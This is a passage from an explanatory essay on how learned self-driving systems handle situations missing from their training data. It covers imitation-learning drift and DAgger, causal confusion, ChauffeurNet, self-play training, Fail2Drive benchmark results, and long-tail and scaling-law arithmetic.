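Most drives will stay well below the bound. A car that never recovered from its first mistake would average about 149 bad steps, because it has a 45% chance of making a mistake during the minute and every later step then counts as bad. If the car always recovered within a second, the average would be about 6. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) define a quantity u, which here is the most bad steps a single mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When ε is measured in the situations the network itself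 reaches, its mistakes add at most uTε bad steps, which is 6 for u = 10. The difference between 6 and 149 in this example comes entirely from the ability to recover, and recordings of good drivers contain very few recoveries.

Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to copy a human player's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, and counted how often the kart fell off. Extra laps of human driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all very similar and none showed how to get back from the edge. In a Super Mario game, a program trained to copy an expert often got stuck up against an obstacle. The expert had always jumped from further back, so the training data had no example of what to do there.

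Current driving models have a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues ran SimLingo on a closed-loop benchmark and found that collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes. The model was often moments from a collision, a situation that was rare in its training data. They think small errors probably built up until the car was in an unfamiliar situation.

A car's own errors can compound until it ends up in a situation unlike its training data, even on an empty street. This is another source of unforeseen situations besides the one critics tend to picture, which is something odd in the road, like Cummings's juggler.

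### DAgger, and why it was hard to use on roads

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a first network to copy the recordings.
2. Let the network drive, and record every situation it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
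4. Add the new pairs of situation and action to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new network on the whole collection, then go back to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can do some of the driving so that the data does not consist mostly of positions from which the car cannot recover. After the last round, the developer keeps the network that performed best in validation.

Training minimises almost the same formula, but the average now runs over situations that the networks reached. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one network in the series has an added cost that grows with uT instead of T². In the racing game, each round used one lap, or about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track.

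The guarantee holds only if some network of the chosen design can match the expert on the pooled data. The method also needs an expert who will answer many queries, and step 2 puts a half-trained network in control, which is safe in a video game but not on a public road. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a human supervisor decides when to take over, which Zhong and colleagues describe as costly and hard to scale. Their own method, which uses a software expert in simulation, improved SimLingo's driving on both familiar and altered routes.

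Even a perfect run of DAgger adds only the situations that arise where the network practises. The network will learn how to recover from a drift towards the kerb, but the pooled data will include no examples of a mattress in the road unless one appears during practice.

### The right action for the wrong reason

A network with low held-out error can still drive badly because of drift. It can also drive badly because it predicts the expert's action from the wrong cue, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) described in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*.

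"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, recorded by a camera that can see the dashboard. In the recordings, the light and the brake go together, so a network can predict braking very accurately from the light alone and ignore the pedestrian ahead. On the road this network fails, because it doesn't brake until the light comes on, and the light stays off until the car brakes. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out, has to rely on the pedestrian and drives well. A shortcut is a cue, like the light, that predicts the right action in the training data but is not the reason the action is right.

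Held-out recordings cannot expose this shortcut, because the light and the brake go together in those as well. Giving a network more information can lower its error on held-out recordings and still make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two networks of the same design, one of which also received the car's recent path. That network predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but when it drove, it went little more than half as far as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though collision counts varied a lot between runs. In their own test on the game Pong, de Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous move in the corner of the screen. The network that saw this also had lower held-out error and played worse.

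Someone has to intervene to distinguish a cause from a shortcut. If an experimenter switches the dashboard light on by hand and the expert keeps driving, the light is not the reason the expert brakes. De Haan and colleagues built a training method on this idea. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs blanked out, let it act with different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the most reward. Because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, they fitted a simple model to the scores instead of trying them all. The method needs inputs that correspond to separate factors, such as "light" and "pedestrian", and raw camera pixels are not separated in this way.

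Causal confusion is also relevant to the claim that learned driving systems are opaque. The network that relies on the light and the one that relies on the pedestrian produce the same outputs on every recording, so a developer who checks only outputs can't tell them apart. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced an output, are one attempt to show what a network relies on.

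Researchers have since catalogued several versions of the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, lists two that matter for cars. In the inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, which is true at nearly every recorded moment of a wait at a red light. In the copycat problem, a network that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. The paper notes that each version has so far needed its own fix, that nobody has shown any of those fixes to work on another version, and that causal confusion is still "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". It also reports that at least one earlier work instead attributed the problem to feedback between a network's actions and its later inputs. Both explanations lead to much the same practical advice,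 which is to judge the network by letting it drive.

### ChauffeurNet: when 30 million examples were not enough

Waymo researchers ran into both problems with ChauffeurNet (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a system meant for a real car. They trained the network on about 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to about 60 days at the wheel. To make the task easier than driving from raw video, a separate perception system drew the scene from above, with the road, the traffic lights and a box for every road user, so the network only had to plan a path. Even so, a network trained only to copy the experts would get stuck behind a car parked at the side of a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have edged past.

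They made four main changes:

- **Invented mistakes.** They took recorded paths, shifted the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the expert had ended up.
- **Penalties.** They added terms to the loss for overlapping another object and for leaving the road. The recordings contained no collisions, so the researchers let some of the invented paths run into things, which gave the penalties something to act on.
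- **Hidden history.** In half of the examples they removed the car's own past positions. Otherwise the network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down, and would never begin to slow by itself.
- **Less copying.** In a random half of the examples they switched off the imitation loss altogether and left only the other terms.

They then compared versions of the network in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the full version recovered every time, while the version that only copied never did. With a parked car in the way, the full version collided in 10% of the variations and every other version in about half. But behind a slow car, the full version twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road, and a version that merely gave less weight to copying did better.

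Bansal and colleagues also ran the kind of intervention needed to detect causal confusion. They removed the stop signs from 20 scenes and the other vehicles from 20 more, and the network stopped only when there was a reason to. On 10,000 recorded test examples, the version trained only to imitate the recorded driving had a lower error than the full version, even though it drove much worse. Choosing between them by held-out error would therefore have selected the worse version.

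ChauffeurNet learned to avoid collisions even though its recordings contained none, so it was not limited to what human drivers happened to do. But engineers had to think of collisions and road edges and write penalties for them, so some of the foresight moved from the driving rules into the training procedure. This left engineers with less to anticipate, because one penalty for overlap covers anything the perception system draws as a box, whereas Uber's software needed a suitable assumption about movement for each class of object.

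Bansal and colleagues reported that their network was sometimes too aggressive in rare situations and not yet fully competitive with conventional planners. They expected that highly interactive driving would need reinforcement learning in simulation.

### What reinforcement learning has changed

By 2026 that expectation had largely come true in research. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists reinforcement learning in reconstructed street scenes among the current ways to address causal confusion, alongside methods that build on ChauffeurNet's approach of hiding the car's past motion from the network. Simulators had also become fast enough to provide the large amount of practice that reinforcement learning needs.

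Rowe and colleagues replace DAgger's human expert with a network trained by reinforcement learning. They first train this small teacher network in a simulator, where it receives exact positions instead of pictures. The teacher practises by self-play, with copies of it driving the other vehicles, and is rewarded or penalised for things like comfort, collisions and leaving the road. The weights on these vary from one driver to the next, so the traffic includes cautious and aggressive drivers. Next, a larger student network drives from simple rendered pictures, makes mistakes, and learns what the teacher would have done at each point. Finally, they retrain only the student's perception on real camera images. Nobody has to sit in a car with a half-trained network, and the teacher can provide as many corrections as the student needs.

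In HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, the self-play student averaged 38.5, compared with 35.7 for a planner of the same design that had copied human paths. But on HUGSIM's "extreme" scenarios, the student scored only 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the human-trained planner.

*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, goes further by training a teacher that starts from random numbers and never copies a human. The teacher practises in simulated worlds built from 922,703 recorded scenes, with up to 196,608 worlds running at once. Training takes about 21 hours on 96 processors. A student that uses only cameras then learns to reproduce the teacher's paths. On the NAVSIM benchmark, the best version of the student scored 95.3, against 94.8 for the human who drove the recorded route.

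Within that score, the student beat the human on progress, 92.5 to 87.5, partly because the humans sometimes hesitated on a clear road. It did slightly worse on avoiding collisions, scoring 99.2 to the human's 100. Xiaomi's team also trained a smaller student three ways. It scored 93.92 when it copied human paths and 93.61 when it copied the teacher's. It reached 94.41 only when the team also had the teacher drive each scene towards different destinations. The improvement therefore came from extra situations that no human had recorded. For the recorded routes, the teacher's paths were, if anything, slightly less useful than the human ones.

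Trial and error should also help with causal confusion. *PerlAD* (2026) argues that it lets a network learn what causes what, whereas imitation picks up spurious correlations. This is plainly right for the brake light, since a simulated car that waits for the light will crash and lose reward. But trial and error corrects only the shortcuts that fail in the simulator. In the standard version of Xiaomi's training worlds, pedestrians follow their recorded tracks whatever the car does, so a policy could come to depend on pedestrians not reacting to it. The camera student in *DriveZero* never practises in an interactive world. It minimises an average error over recorded frames, much as in the imitation formula but with the teacher's path in place of the human's, so drift and shortcuts remain possible at that last stage.

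Self-play has further drawbacks. Gigaflow, the best-known self-play system, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, but *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce its approach that fell short of its performance. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies which maximise reward can drift away from human habits, behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. Copying human driving has an advantage here because recordings contain many small conventions that nobody has written into a reward, such as who goes first when two cars meet at a gap. Some researchers therefore add a little human driving data back in, but *TerraZero* (2026) argues that this ties the policy to the recorded distribution again.

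*TerraZero* also makes the best case for using self-play to prepare cars for unforeseen situations. Recorded traffic is mostly mundane and hand-made scenarios are "inevitably incomplete", while opponents that improve along with the learner generate harder encounters without anyone designing them. Those encounters are new combinations of what the simulator already contains. In the simulator that Rowe and colleagues built, every road user and fixed obstacle is a plain box. A planner trained there can learn to go around a box in its lane without recordings of mattresses, but the car's perception system must still detect a mattress in a real camera image and represent it as a box. Simulated pedestrians are also boxes, without arms, so practice there cannot prepare a network for a police officer's hand signals.

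## Controlled tests on situations absent from training

Researchers need to know which situations a network was trained on to test how it handles a kind that was absent from its training. In a simulator they can choose the training scenarios themselves, but most benchmarks don't use this control.

Much closed-loop research uses CARLA, an open driving simulator with ready-made scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a parked car jutting into the lane. Developers usually train a network on these scenarios and then test it on the same ones in other places. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark, has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of scenario, and Zhong and colleagues treat it as a test of familiar driving. CARLA's standard parked car always stands in the same position, so a network could score as well on the benchmark by learning to swerve at that arrangement as by learning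 to avoid obstacles in general.

### One hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduced the benchmark on which Patiño Idarraga and colleagues later tested their safety guard. The benchmark covers 17 new classes of scenario and has 200 routes, averaging 219 metres, in 100 pairs. The two routes in a pair share the same road, start, destination and traffic, and differ only in one unfamiliar element. For example, a deer crosses instead of a pedestrian, a parked car stands at an odd angle, or a construction site is missing its warning sign. Developers may not train on any of the new routes, scenarios or objects, but they may start from a network trained on ordinary pictures and text. A model may therefore have seen deer in photographs, but not in its driving data.

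This comes close to the test that could refute the statistical reading, because it leaves whole kinds of scene out of the driving data, is closed-loop, and includes several classes in which stopping is the wrong response.

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models and one hand-written "expert" program three times each. A run succeeded if the car finished the route without colliding, committing a traffic violation or getting stuck.

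| Model | Input | Success, familiar routes | Success, altered routes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
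| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Hand-written expert | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' mean success rate fell from 63.0% to 48.0%. On average, a model lost 22.8% of its own starting success rate.

The losses depended heavily on what the car had to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues compared a combined score for the four models that did well on familiar routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0). This was the harmonic mean of the success rate and the "driving score", which is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. The combined score fell by 7.2% where the car had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, by 33.6% where it had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 53.6% where it had to do something it had rarely or never seen done.

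### The blocked road and the printed wall

Fully blocked roads are one class of test that needs new behaviour, because in CARLA's standard scenarios a car can always get past the obstacle. Here, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole width of the road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove them. All four models often failed to stop. TransFuser++ lost 26.7% of its combined score and PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5%.

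In another class, a large wall blocks the road. In four of the five cases, the wall has a full-size photograph of a road on it. All four models scored about 100 on the same stretch of road without the wall and zero with it. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in the picture.

An optical illusion explains only part of this result. TransFuser++ has lidar, which should detect a flat surface whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 receives no images. Both still failed every time, so for them the wall was probably equivalent to any other blocked road.

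The models also had trouble with a less contrived hazard, a small group of people walking along the lane. The car should follow at a distance or overtake safely. SimLingo hit someone in 87% of cases, and its combined score dropped from 98.5 to 19.7. SimLingo can also describe the scene in words, and its descriptions often included a car or cyclist that was not there.

### Detecting an obstacle and still driving into it

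Of the seven learned models, PlanT 2.0 scored highest on familiar routes but lost the largest share of its score on altered ones, where it fell behind TransFuser++. Poor perception can't explain this drop, because the simulator gives PlanT 2.0 the true positions of the objects around it, while TransFuser++ has to work from sensors.

A learned planner can fail even when it is given the information about a scene directly, because its training didn't cover how to use that information. The hand-written expert's small loss therefore doesn't mean that perception is the only difficulty.

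The same problem occurs within a single network, TransFuser++, which outputs detected objects alongside a driving plan. On one blocked road, it correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed, and crashed. Its training rewarded good detections and good plans, but required them to be consistent only in the situations it covered, which did not include waiting behind an obstacle that closed the road.

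This weakens the argument that readable intermediate outputs help engineers find mistakes. An engineer can trace a mistake to a wrong label such as "trash", but the TransFuser++ log would contain a correct label followed by a collision. The label is still useful because a separate safety check could use a simple rule to brake for the detected vehicle, whatever the network planned.

TransFuser++ also failed to detect unfamiliar objects, as most people would expect. In a test class with large, unusual objects in the lane, the obstacle was clearly visible in its lidar data, but the model reported no object. Its combined score in this class was 22.8, and the other three models scored below 12. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain these results, because the models were already poor at steering around ordinary obstacles.

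### Finding the shortcut by removing it

Each Fail2Drive pair is also an intervention of the kind that de Haan and colleagues used to tell causes from shortcuts.

The construction sites gave the clearest results. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign blocking the lane, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero, while SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. They think TransFuser++ had learned what the standard site looks like to lidar. The three models had therefore learned different things from much the same scenario, and their scores on the standard version did not show this.

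PlanT 2.0's shortcut also caused the opposite mistake. The model made a large evasive manoeuvre when a single mailbox stood on the centre line, well clear of the car's path, probably because cones stand in a similar place in CARLA's construction scenario.

Other pairs revealed narrower learned behaviors. CARLA's standard scenarios include emergency vehicles that cross a junction when the test car has priority. When an ordinary car crossed instead, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often. They seem to have learned to yield to emergency vehicles rather than to anything about to cross their path. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ braked more reliably for deer and zebras than for pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD also tended to draw its detection box around the animal's legs.

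For the benchmark, Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested a version of Cummings's kudzu-covered stop sign, obscuring or damaging stop signs in five ways, including with snow and stickers. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ behaved as before. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but its stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of routes because it stopped too far back from the line, which CARLA penalises. None of the tests used kudzu, and a network might partly rely on the layout of the junction, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a sign has to match the training images exactly.

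### What the losses imply for the argument

The learned models were about three quarters as successful on altered routes as on the original ones. This overstates how well they handled the changes, because in five of the 17 classes the correct response is to drive on as normal. For example, a model could pass the test with a crowd on the pavement without detecting the crowd, and another class has a construction site that closes only the opposite lane.

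The scenes where the car had to brake for something unfamiliar are better evidence against the literal claim that self-driving cars can handle only situations they were trained on. CARLA's standard crossing scenarios contain only people, yet the stronger models often stopped for animals, so they had learned something broader than a set of recorded pedestrians.

The test supports the statistical reading. All seven learned models did worse when a single element moved outside their training distribution, and the largest drops came where the training data contained no example of the right behaviour. The results also bear on the conceptual reading, because they show that the networks' concepts were much more limited than a teenager's. A teenager who can stop for a pedestrian and drive around a parked car will also stop for a truck that blocks both lanes. The networks had practised both stopping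 and going around things, but they still often hit the truck.

The expert program's 95.3% in the table is weaker evidence for hand-written rules than it appears, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the program to handle their new scenarios, mainly to check that each route was possible. The score shows that engineers can write rules for situations they already know about, as Uber's did after Tempe. A fair test of foresight would use rules written before anyone had thought of the new scenarios.

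### Practice that carries over to blocked roads

Zhong and colleagues report the most encouraging result for learned drivers. They trained SimLingo further on about 51,000 corrective examples, which they collected with RoG-DAgger, their variant of DAgger, on CARLA training routes that do not overlap with Fail2Drive.

On the altered routes, the success rate rose from 55% to 63% and the combined score from 31.2 to 62.0, with gains in almost all of the classes that needed new behaviour. On fully blocked roads, the car succeeded 80% of the time. It also drove around a children's slide in the road, although its driving data contained no slides. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the network learned to slow down for obstacles in general by practising near-collisions it had generated itself.

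That explanation is plausible, and it would mean that practice in one set of situations can prepare a network for others. But the training routes included a scenario called "BlockedIntersection", so the car may have had practice with a similar obstruction. Zhong and colleagues also replaced SimLingo's underlying vision-language model with a newer one, but found that this alone made little difference on familiar routes.

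Even after the improvement, the car succeeded in only 20% of the wall tests. In one failure, it seemed to detect the wall at close range but braked too little to avoid it. It also drove more hesitantly. In scenes where it should have carried on, its combined score fell from 86.8 to 80.7. It completed only 60% of the routes with a construction site off to the right, but all of them when the site was absent. Zhong and colleagues think it had become too cautious near irregular construction sites.

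### Do newer and larger systems close the gap?

Fail2Drive tested research models, which can be quite small. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists at least 39 million trained parameters for TransFuser++ and at least 300 million for SimLingo. The models also learned from simulated driving, so they may depend on regularities that real streets lack. Gerstenecker and colleagues make claims only about simulation, not real cars.

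Newer models succeed more often on both familiar and altered routes, but a large gap remains between the two. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that TransFuser v6 succeeded on 93.3% of familiar routes and 70.7% of altered ones, while BridgeDrive succeeded on 95.0% and 75.0%. These are relative drops of 24% and 21%, about the same as the original average. Tests on familiar routes alone would make either model seem to have nearly solved the problem.

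*AutoAgent0* describes a system that adds checks to a trained driving model. Separate detectors examine the scene, and a rule-based program scores each path the driving model proposes. If no path passes, a large general-purpose model such as Anthropic's Opus 5 chooses from 15 recovery manoeuvres, including creeping forward, reversing and briefly using the next lane. With this system, the driving model SparseDriveV2 went from 52.7% to 81.0% on altered routes and from 74.0% to 85.7% on familiar ones, so the gap shrank from 21 points to 5. In one example, the car stopped for a wall with a road printed on it and drove on once the wall was gone.

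The simulator pauses while the general-purpose model processes a request. A typical request to Opus 5 took 4.7 seconds, during which a real car at 30 mph would travel about 63 metres. The developers also trained additional detectors on simulated pedestrians and obstacles, but didn't measure how much of the gain came from them. Some of the gain probably came from the rest of the system, because it improved SparseDriveV2 from 48.8% to 63.6% without those detectors on a photorealistic benchmark of dangerous events. Engineers wrote the 15 manoeuvres by hand, and the developers acknowledge that the system can't recover in ways these manoeuvres don't cover.

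Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, came closer to a fair test of whether driving skills programmed in advance help in unforeseen situations. They added a small set of these skills to trained networks, along with a small vision-language model that identifies which skill the scene calls for. The skill for passing an obstacle computes a path from how far the object extends into the road and how much free space is left, so it doesn't need a list of every possible object. They developed the system on Bench2Drive and other standard CARLA routes, then ran it unchanged on Fail2Drive. The success rate over all 200 routes rose from 64.0% to 82.0% with one network, AutoMoT, and from 67.2% to 80.0% with another, SimLingo.

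These figures combine familiar and altered routes, and SimLingo also gained a lidar-based detector, so they don't show exactly how much the skills helped with unfamiliar elements. Still, they are evidence against the claim that hand-written software handles only what its engineers foresaw, at least when the engineers write rules about space and movement instead of particular objects. Huang and colleagues later reached 89.0% and 92.0%, but only after AI coding agents had revised the skills using some of the Fail2Drive routes, so those scores no longer measure how the system handles unforeseen situations.

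### Problems with the measurements

Some Fail2Drive classes contain very few routes. The wall class has five, so a single success changes its success rate by 20 percentage points. Each pair also compares only two conditions, so the benchmark can show that a network fails but not how large a change is needed to make it fail. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) addresses this second limitation by varying one measured factor over many versions of a scene to find the point where the car's behaviour changes.

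The driving score can also hide serious failures. RoG-DAgger scored 68.5 out of 100 on the wall, even though it failed on four routes out of five. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues object that the score penalises a collision and a stalled car alike, and propose that benchmarks treat a cautious stop and a crash as different outcomes. The success rate also counts both as failures, so it would not improve if a system replaced every crash with a needless stop.

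### Rare scenes from real roads

Real recordings avoid the artificial look of a simulator, but they make controlled comparisons much harder. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took 151 scenes from a public Waymo dataset of rare and difficult situations. They compared the path each planner proposed with the one an expert driver had taken to see whether the planner's path added any danger.

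Poutine, a planner built on a vision-language model, added at least one threat in 65% of scenes. RAP, a more conventional end-to-end planner, did so in 51%. These figures cover more than immediate danger, because the annotators were told to flag every plausible future risk and the 32 categories include poor-quality driving. Collision-related threats appeared in 17% of scenes for Poutine and 9% for RAP. Sun and colleagues had to rebuild Poutine because its developers had not released it.

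The test was not closed-loop, so neither planner could correct its path as the scene developed. The scenes were rare, but Sun and colleagues did not establish that similar ones were missing from the planners' training data. They also didn't mark ordinary scenes the same way, so their results can't separate the danger caused by unfamiliarity from the danger the planners would have added on any street.

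## Whether more data, recorded or generated, can cover the unforeseen

The performance of the learned models in Fail2Drive fell most where their training data contained no example of the right behaviour. The usual remedy is to collect the missing examples. Whether that can be enough depends on how many kinds of unusual event there are, how rare each is, and how much a network learns about one kind from examples of another.

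### The arithmetic of the long tail

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are a million kinds of odd event and that each occurs on average once in a billion miles. A car then meets some odd event every 1,000 miles. A fleet that has driven 200 million miles, roughly Waymo's total in 2026, will have met any given kind 0.2 times on average, and the chance that it has never met that kind is

e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82

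So after 200,000 unusual events, the fleet still hasn't seen about 82% of the kinds. It meets a new kind about every 1,220 miles, compared with every 1,000 miles on its first day, when every event was new.

Developers don't know how many kinds of odd event exist, but the Good–Turing estimate works without that number. In this example, about 163,700 kinds would appear exactly once in the log of 200,000 events. Dividing 163,700 by 200,000 gives 82%, the true chance that the next odd event will be of a new kind.

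How quickly more driving reduces that chance depends on how many kinds of surprise there are and how rare each one is. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers would fix them all. The other car faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. The same testing would reveal only 1% of them, and after engineers fixed those, the car would still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

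Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail, meaning that much of the risk comes from events so rare that testing misses most of them. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a tail could rule out a simple "drive/fail/fix" approach to development.

The table compares the hypothetical million kinds of odd event with a heavier tail, also hypothetical, of 100 million kinds that each occur once in 100 billion miles. In both cases, a car meets an odd event every 1,000 miles.

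| Miles driven | Million kinds: share unseen | Million kinds: miles per new kind | 100 million kinds: share unseen | 100 million kinds: miles per new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 82% | 1,220 | 99.8% | 1,002 |
| 1 billion | 37% | 2,720 | 99% | 1,010 |
| 10 billion | 0.005% | 22 million | 90% | 1,105 |

After 200 million miles, the two fleets would have had much the same experience on the road. After 10 billion, one would have encountered almost every kind of situation in its tail, while the other would have encountered only a small fraction of those in its own. Real tails contain both more common and rarer kinds, so a developer should expect progress to be quick at first and much slower later.

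A rare event can belong to the training distribution and still be missing from the training data. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares this to buying a million Powerball tickets to learn what the lottery pays. The sample would probably not include the grand prize, the payout people care about most, because the odds of winning it are about 1 in 292 million. He thinks of a severe crash in the same way, as a rare outcome that brings a large loss instead of a large prize.

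### When one example covers many kinds

An unseen kind of event is a problem only if the network needs an example of that kind. Suppose the million kinds fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and one example from a group teaches the network how to handle the whole group. One group might be "solid thing resting on the road, so go around it", which would include mattresses, ladders and shredded tyres. The fleet meets each group about once every million miles, or 200 times in 200 million miles, so the chance that it has missed a particular group is e^(−200), which is effectively zero. The network can then handle all million kinds, including the 82% that the fleet hasn't seen.

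The long-tail argument therefore also needs to assume that networks generalise narrowly. Fail2Drive partly supports this assumption. The stronger models grouped deer with people but did not include a truck that blocked the whole road, which suggests that they do generalise, but less broadly than a person does.

Grouping can also go wrong when two scenes look alike but call for different actions. Koopman describes a person resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. In the first scene, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go, but in the second it has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the essential difference here is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. A network that put both scenes in one group would learn the wrong response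 to the worker from every ordinary stop sign in its training data.

Just 100 ordinary elements can form 161,700 different combinations of three. Most of those combinations make no difference to how a car should drive, and nobody knows how many do. Koopman once slowed down because something seemed off about a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see, and he would have snagged the leash if he had driven between them.

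### How error falls as recordings accumulate

In 2025, two industrial research teams measured what more driving data buys. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. They trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable numbers. Each network received five seconds of tracked positions, along with the map and the traffic lights, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. When the team increased the network's size, the data and the computing together, the error closely followed

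L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where C is the amount of computing, and a, b and L∞ are constants fitted to the results. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows, but each further improvement costs more than the last. L∞ is a floor that the curve approaches and never crosses. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know what causes it. Some of it may be unavoidable, since a driver at a junction can reasonably turn either way and no network could know which. They suspect that the size of the dataset, the overlap between examples and the sparse description of each scene matter more.

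Better prediction also led to better driving. When the team gave the networks a route to follow in closed-loop simulation, the number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve, again towards a floor. Failures included collisions and runs in which the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the count reflects driving style as well as danger. The team broke down prediction errors by type of road user but not by how rare the situation was. The average error can keep falling even if predictions for some rare kind of event never improve.

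Baniodeh and colleagues point out that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates the recordings. For the same amount of computing, the best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than the best language models, so they were trained on far more data for their size. The team suggests this is partly because a network needs more data to learn the less common ways of driving.

They also found that networks trained on other road users' driving, but never on the Waymo car's own path, could still predict that path reasonably well. Ten miles of watching other road users were as useful as two or three miles of demonstration by Waymo's driver. A fleet may therefore learn from odd events that happen to the cars around it. But Waymo's own sensors recorded all the observations, so the other road users were driving in the same places and conditions as the Waymo car.

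*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the effect of rarity. The researchers, mainly at the chip company NVIDIA, trained an end-to-end network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries and tested it in regions absent from the training data. For each of three manoeuvres, they measured the distance between the car's predicted position three seconds ahead and its real one.

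| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Error after 4,096 hours | Error after 8,192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m |
| Changing lane | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m |

Over the whole range, the error fell faster for lane keeping than for lane changes, which also had a higher floor relative to their starting error. That suggests rarer manoeuvres benefit less from more data. The last doubling of the data fits this pattern less well, because it cut the error by about 2.5% for both lane keeping and lane changes and by 3.5% for turns. None of these manoeuvres is rare in Koopman's sense. Lane changes make up 3% of the 8,192 hours, or about 246 hours, while a mattress in the road might take up ten seconds.

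The team estimated that reducing the overall error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, a 3% reduction 29,000 and a 5% reduction 273,000. Earlier estimates fitted to part of the data had mostly been too optimistic. But these figures apply to a small network. A larger one matched the small network's best overall result with about 3,000 hours of driving, and for lane changes it needed 78% less data. A developer who sees progress stall on a less common manoeuvre may need a bigger network as well as more recordings.

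In closed-loop tests on two simulated highways with little traffic, the gains stopped early. The car drove about a kilometre before leaving the road, and training on more than 256 hours of driving did not increase that distance. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to drift, which DAgger addresses. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), which used about 30,000 hours of driving, likewise reports a steady improvement on recorded drives that did not carry over to closed-loop tests.

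Baniodeh and colleagues did see their closed-loop results keep improving, and they credit a simple design and a comparison in which only the scale changed. Their networks also took tracked objects as input, so the artificial look of simulated camera images could not have worsened their performance.

The choice of recordings matters as well as the quantity. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones in the 30,000-hour experiment. A developer can apply this only to rare scenarios that someone has already identified.

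### A mathematical case for slow progress on rare events

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that rare events are harder to learn than their rarity alone would suggest. Both work for Mobileye, which develops driving technology and promotes its own workaround.

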